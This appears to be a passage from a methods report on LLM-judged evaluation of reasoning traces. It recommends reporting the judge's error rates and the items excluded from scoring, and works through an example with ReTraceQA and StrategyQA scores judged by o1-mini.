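- *The judge's error rates.* The evaluator should measure the share of sound and of flawed traces accepted for each model, and state how many human labels the rates rest on. If the rates come from older traces, the corrected score belongs beside the raw one and shouldn't replace it.
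- *Excluded items.* The report should say how many questions and traces the evaluator removed and why. It should also cover refusals and unfinished answers. Kelly and colleagues count these as failures, which gives Claude Opus 5.5 a family score of 63.0%. Counting them as correct would raise it to 67.4%.

A short report for ReTraceQA's yes-or-no questions could read as follows. Seven small models averaged 61.9% accuracy on StrategyQA. When o1-mini was shown the official answers and applied ReTraceQA's rule for errors, it accepted the traces behind 36.2% of all answers. On earlier human-labelled traces from the same models, it had accepted 84.5% of sound traces and 7.9% of flawed ones. Correcting for those rates would put the score at about 37%. However, the annotators had removed 54 faulty questions from the earlier set, and nobody has measured o1-mini's error rates on the new traces.
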